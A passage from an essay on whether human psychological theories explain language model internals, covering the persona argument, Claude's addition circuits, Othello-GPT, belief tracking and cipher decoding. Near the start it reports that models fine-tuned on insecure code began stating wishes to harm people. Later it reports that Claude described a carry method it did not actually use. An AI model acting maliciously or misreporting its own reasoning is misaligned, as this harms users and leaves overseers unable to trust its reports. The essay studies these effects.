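Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offer a reason to think human psychology is a sensible place to start despite these dangers. During its initial training, a model learns to predict text, much of which is by and about people. It can better continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job if it represents what each of them wants and believes. The model therefore learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

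The argument can explain some surprising results. Models trained to write insecure code also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people. This makes sense if training adjusts a character, because someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the user requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Researchers also found a feature in GPT-4o that controlled the harmful behaviour and was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

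If a chatbot shows a human bias in its answers, the bias may belong more to the character the model is portraying than to the model itself, and the model's computations may be nothing like the ones that cause the bias in people. Researchers could test this by asking the model to play a careful statistician and seeing whether the bias disappears.

The boundary between character and model isn't entirely clear, either. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a dangerous one, and had it continue the message. It continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model before its assistant training typically gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected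 text that was not in the Assistant's voice.

The persona argument is also difficult to refute. Marks and colleagues count human-like behaviour in its favour, but often attribute un-human mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to simulate the persona. That may well be right, but if both kinds of behaviour fit the argument, neither is strong evidence for it. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that interpretability tools may be best at finding the features a model learned from human text, which would make models look more human-like than they are.

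I​t seems to me that the argument supports some psychological theories much better than others.

The explanation that a model learned a human-like pattern from its training text is strongest for content that people put into writing. Text records which situations frighten people, which animals they mistake for fish and which numbers they mention most, so a model could learn all of this by predicting text. The pleasantness axis that researchers found in several models is a good example of such a pattern.

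Text contains much less information about the steps of human thought. It doesn't record how long a reader's eyes rested on a word, or how a mental context drifted as someone memorised a list. Training does little to make a model copy such steps unless they leave traces in what people write. Some do, such as the memory failures that cause agreement errors, but a model can learn to make the errors without having the memory failures. This fits the results on free recall, where some attention heads had human-like curves but the models' outputs did not.

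A human-like process could still arise for a different reason. Llama may have come to use something like temporal-difference learning because it is a good way to learn from delayed rewards, whether or not any text describes people doing it. The case for testing that theory is that people and models both have to learn from delayed rewards, and the persona argument adds little to it.

### Would another model give the same result?

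Trott points out that it isn't obvious what it means for two models to have the same mechanism, and distinguishes five things that might carry over:

| What might carry over | What it would mean for an attention head |
|---|---|
| Function | Heads in both models do the same job |
| Position | They are at a similar depth |
| Development | They form at a similar point in training |
| Relations | They work with the same kinds of other components |
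| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum requirement. A psychological theory rarely gives a reason to expect a mechanism at a particular layer, so a difference in layer need not count against the theory.

In Trott's own test of development, the average correlation was 0.99 between versions of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But the test measured only where the heads attended, so it did not establish that they made the same contribution to the models' predictions.

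Agreement between models can also be less informative than it looks. If ten models learned from much the same web text, a rival explanation based on word frequency will probably apply to all ten. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of the starting weights, but it does little to rule out word frequency. Comparing two models trained on texts with different word frequencies could be a better test than adding ten more models trained on similar texts.

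The available models are also not a representative sample, because companies and research groups chose which ones to build and release. The largest model in Trott's test had only 410 million parameters. Even among models this small, the larger ones developed the attention pattern earlier and more strongly, so researchers can't assume that a mechanism will look the same in a much larger system.

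## Where do models work in ways that human theories did not suggest?

Researchers who start from a human theory look for the mechanisms it describes, so they may overlook one that works differently. For example, the theory of a mental number line gave them no reason to look for Llama 3's separate codes for each digit. In three other cases, involving addition, a board game and stories about beliefs, researchers have traced enough of a model's workings to see where the natural human guess was wrong or incomplete.

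### Adding 36 and 59

Many people learn at school to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. A researcher who assumed a model does the same would look for a hidden state that records the carry.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models from 2024. The researchers used the technique from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) to replace the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable substitute that had 30 million features. They then traced which features contributed to an answer.

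Claude worked on the sum along two paths at the same time. One path estimated the size of the answer and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This method doesn't need a carry. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one. The two methods should produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry will answer 85, but a model with a poor estimate could answer 85 or 105. It could also be off by 10 on a sum like 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry.

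When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They traced its answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths. They attribute this to Claude having learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it uses the human method.

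The feature for 6 + 9 was also active where a theory of mental arithmetic would give no reason to look for it, such as just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

The schoolbook method partly describes how Claude adds, since Claude seems to have memorised single-digit sums, as many people do. The method is also an incomplete theory of human arithmetic, because people estimate too. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their technique gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does.

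### Whose discs are on the board?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves until it could predict legal ones. The training data contained no rules or pictures of the board, so the researchers used probes to test whether the model kept track of the board anyway.

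They trained the probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and non-linear probes did well, as if the model stored the board in some complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Their probes recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

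| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

For comparison, guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%.

A simple example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose that one number in the hidden state records whose disc is on a square, and another records whose turn it is:

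| Colour of the disc | Player to move | Mine (1) or yours (−1) | Black's turn (1) or white's (−1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product of the two numbers gives the colour, but no weighted sum of them separates the black discs from the white ones, so a linear probe fails. A non-linear probe can combine the numbers in other ways, so the original probes may have computed the colour themselves.

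Nanda found the new labels by examining individual neurons, not by starting from a theory. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that some neurons were active on every other move. One responded on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held the player's own. The neuron also seemed to require C0 to be empty. These three squares lie on a diagonal, which suggests that the neuron detects when a disc placed on C0 would capture the one on D1.

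To check whether the model used this information, Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc in the hidden states and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when the researchers did not change the hidden states. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

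From about the middle of the game, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, although a person would expect it to work out the board first. It may be able to use simpler cues when few empty squares are left. Changing the board represented in the hidden states still changed the moves late in the game, so the model probably finds legal moves in more than one way.

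A theory of how people play Othello might well have suggested the right labels, because a player needs to know which discs are their own. An onlooker would describe the discs as black and white. Nanda and colleagues, however, present the choice of labels as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions".

### Who knows what is in the cup?

In the classic Sally–Anne test of whether children understand other people's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to separate what Sally believes from what is true. According to one family of theories, people do this with general knowledge about minds, such as the rule that people know about what they have seen. According to another, they imagine themselves in Sally's place.

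Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied simpler stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should say that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and should answer "unknown" if the question is about what Carla believes is in the bottle. The researchers concluded that the model finds "coffee" in four steps:

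1. It marks each character, object and drink by its order in the story, so Carla is the second character.
2. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which also has a marker of its own, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their markers to the last token of the prompt. Attention then finds the drink with matching markers and retrieves "second drink".
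4. It uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

The markers work like pointers in a computer program, which store the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself.

The best evidence for the pointers is an answer that would make no sense without them. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They saved the hidden state at the last token of this prompt and inserted it at the same place in the prompt about beer and coffee. When they inserted it after layer 56 of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the model answered "tea". When they inserted it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the hidden state must have carried something like "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. They also studied a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters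 and a Llama model with 405 billion.

Some stories also said that one character could see what the other did. In those stories, the model used another marker, attached to the sentence about who could see whom, to retrieve information about the character being watched. This resembles the rule that people know about what they have seen, but the evidence about exactly what the model retrieves is preliminary.

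Neither family of theories suggests markers for order of mention, but this doesn't refute them. The theories concern how people work out what someone else believes, and in the basic stories the model may only need to find out who filled what. It could use the same method to answer a question that doesn't involve beliefs, such as which drink Carla poured. Researchers could test this by inserting the same hidden states while the model answers such questions. If the results were the same, the pointers would be a general way to keep track of a story, which is roughly how Prakash and colleagues describe them.

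The characters in these stories also lack information, whereas Sally has a false belief. The researchers report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, a separate collection of stories about beliefs. A test closer to the psychology experiments would apply the lens to a Sally–Anne story. If the model has to override the object's true location, "box" should rank above "basket" in the earlier layers, and "basket" should rank higher in the later ones.

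### Starting from the training task

Researchers can also make predictions without a theory of the human mind. Biologists expected birds that bury seeds and return for them months later to have good spatial memory, and Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on memory tests than a related species that relies less on stored seeds. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied the same reasoning to language models. It led them to expect the effect of common answers they found when GPT-4 counted letters, and to expect models to do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones.

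One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". They derived the effect of a common answer from Bayes' rule:

probability of an answer given the input ∝ probability of the input given the answer × probability of the answer

When decoding a cipher, GPT-4 once turned the unusual name "Annathon" into "Annabeth". Suppose the model applied the cipher imperfectly, so that it treated the coded letters as 20 times as probable if the name was "Annathon" than if it was "Annabeth", but "Annabeth" was 100 times as common in text. "Annabeth" would then be 5 times as probable overall. A perfect decoder would assign "Annabeth" zero probability, however common the name.

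McCoy and colleagues also counted examples of each shift in a large collection of web text. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4's accuracy followed the same pattern:

| Shift | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | Below 3% |

A shift of 2 should be harder than 1 and easier than 3 for a person who counts along the alphabet. GPT-4's accuracy instead collapses at 2, as the training task predicts. The training task explains the result at 13 less well, because 13 was the most common shift in the web text but not GPT-4's best. Accuracy at 13 also fell from 51% to 13% when the answer was an improbable string of words.

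In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task. Both models are now old, and these tasks may be easy for the leading systems of late 2026.

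We can infer much less about what happens inside a model from its training task, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, and the inference can mislead. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line, because models write one word at a time. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the final word, but only if the researchers intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

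### Starting from the network

The poem and the Othello neuron show how researchers can discover a mechanism by examining components and asking what each one does. Researchers can also predict a mechanism from the network's design. Each layer mostly multiplies its input by matrices, so later layers can use information most easily if it is stored linearly. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted for this reason that the non-linear Othello probes were drawing on some simpler, linear code. Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, expected the code to be truly non-linear, but it turned out to be linear, as Olah had predicted.

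Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that research on internals has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected, while experiments with prompts have revealed abilities nobody was looking for, such as solving more problems when told to think step by step. The Othello labels and the rhyme planning are exceptions among the findings on internals, but researchers still describe the features they find in human terms, such as "ends in 6", and may overlook features that have no convenient name.

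*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* applies this approach at a much larger scale. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features, mainly from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and sorted the features into 270 groups by which tasks activated them. They called these groups "parcels", after the regions on brain maps. One parcel, for example, responds to contradictions between two statements. The researchers described each parcel and linked the parcels to a list of abilities collected from earlier research.

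The descriptions were better than descriptions of random groups at predicting which new examples would activate a parcel. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability also lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. But the researchers had used activity, the effects of interventions and similarity of meaning to choose the links, so tests that use the same measures are convincing only on examples that were not used to choose them. The list of abilities also came from people, so the map may be a poor guide to abilities that nobody has thought to list.

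### Which source predicts something the others do not?

A theory is useful if it predicts a result that researchers would not otherwise have expected. Reasoning from the training task predicted the cipher result, and reasoning from the network's design predicted the linear Othello code. The "mine" and "yours" labels are less clear-cut. Nanda found them by examining neurons, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to which player, so someone who started from the task could have predicted the labels.

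Human theories have also had successes. Temporal-difference learning gave Demircan and colleagues an exact formula for a prediction error, and they found a feature in Llama that tracked it. Neither next-word prediction nor the network's design suggests that formula. A researcher who found the same feature by inspecting components might have labelled it "points in a game". Hu and colleagues also predicted that measures comparing two cities across the layers would matter more when people could see both options. A theory of only the training task or the network does not cover people's responses. The map of parcels has also led to a result about people, by suggesting the decision strategies that improved existing models of human choice.

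When models continue a list, their behavior is closer to what is expected from induction heads than to human recall. Induction heads would make a model produce the next word in the list, whereas a person's chance of recalling a word falls gradually with its distance from the last word recalled.

Studies of anchoring, emotion and belief have mostly tested one kind of hypothesis at a time, so it is unclear whether the human theory predicts more than the alternatives there. Addition would be a good place to run the full comparison, because each source makes a definite prediction about the same sums:

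| Source | Prediction for two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| The schoolbook method | Removing the carry spoils only the sums that need one |
| The training task | Sums are easier when the answer is a common number in text |
| The paths traced in Claude | Removing the last-digit path leaves answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit |
| A map of functions | Suppressing the parcels for arithmetic harms addition more than spelling |

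The map's prediction would probably hold whichever way the model adds, so testing it would not help researchers choose between the methods. The schoolbook prediction has already done badly in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the supposed carry hardly affected accuracy. But researchers traced the two paths in Claude, and Llama may add in some third way. Researchers would need to write down all the predictions before tracing how a model adds, and test them all on that same model.
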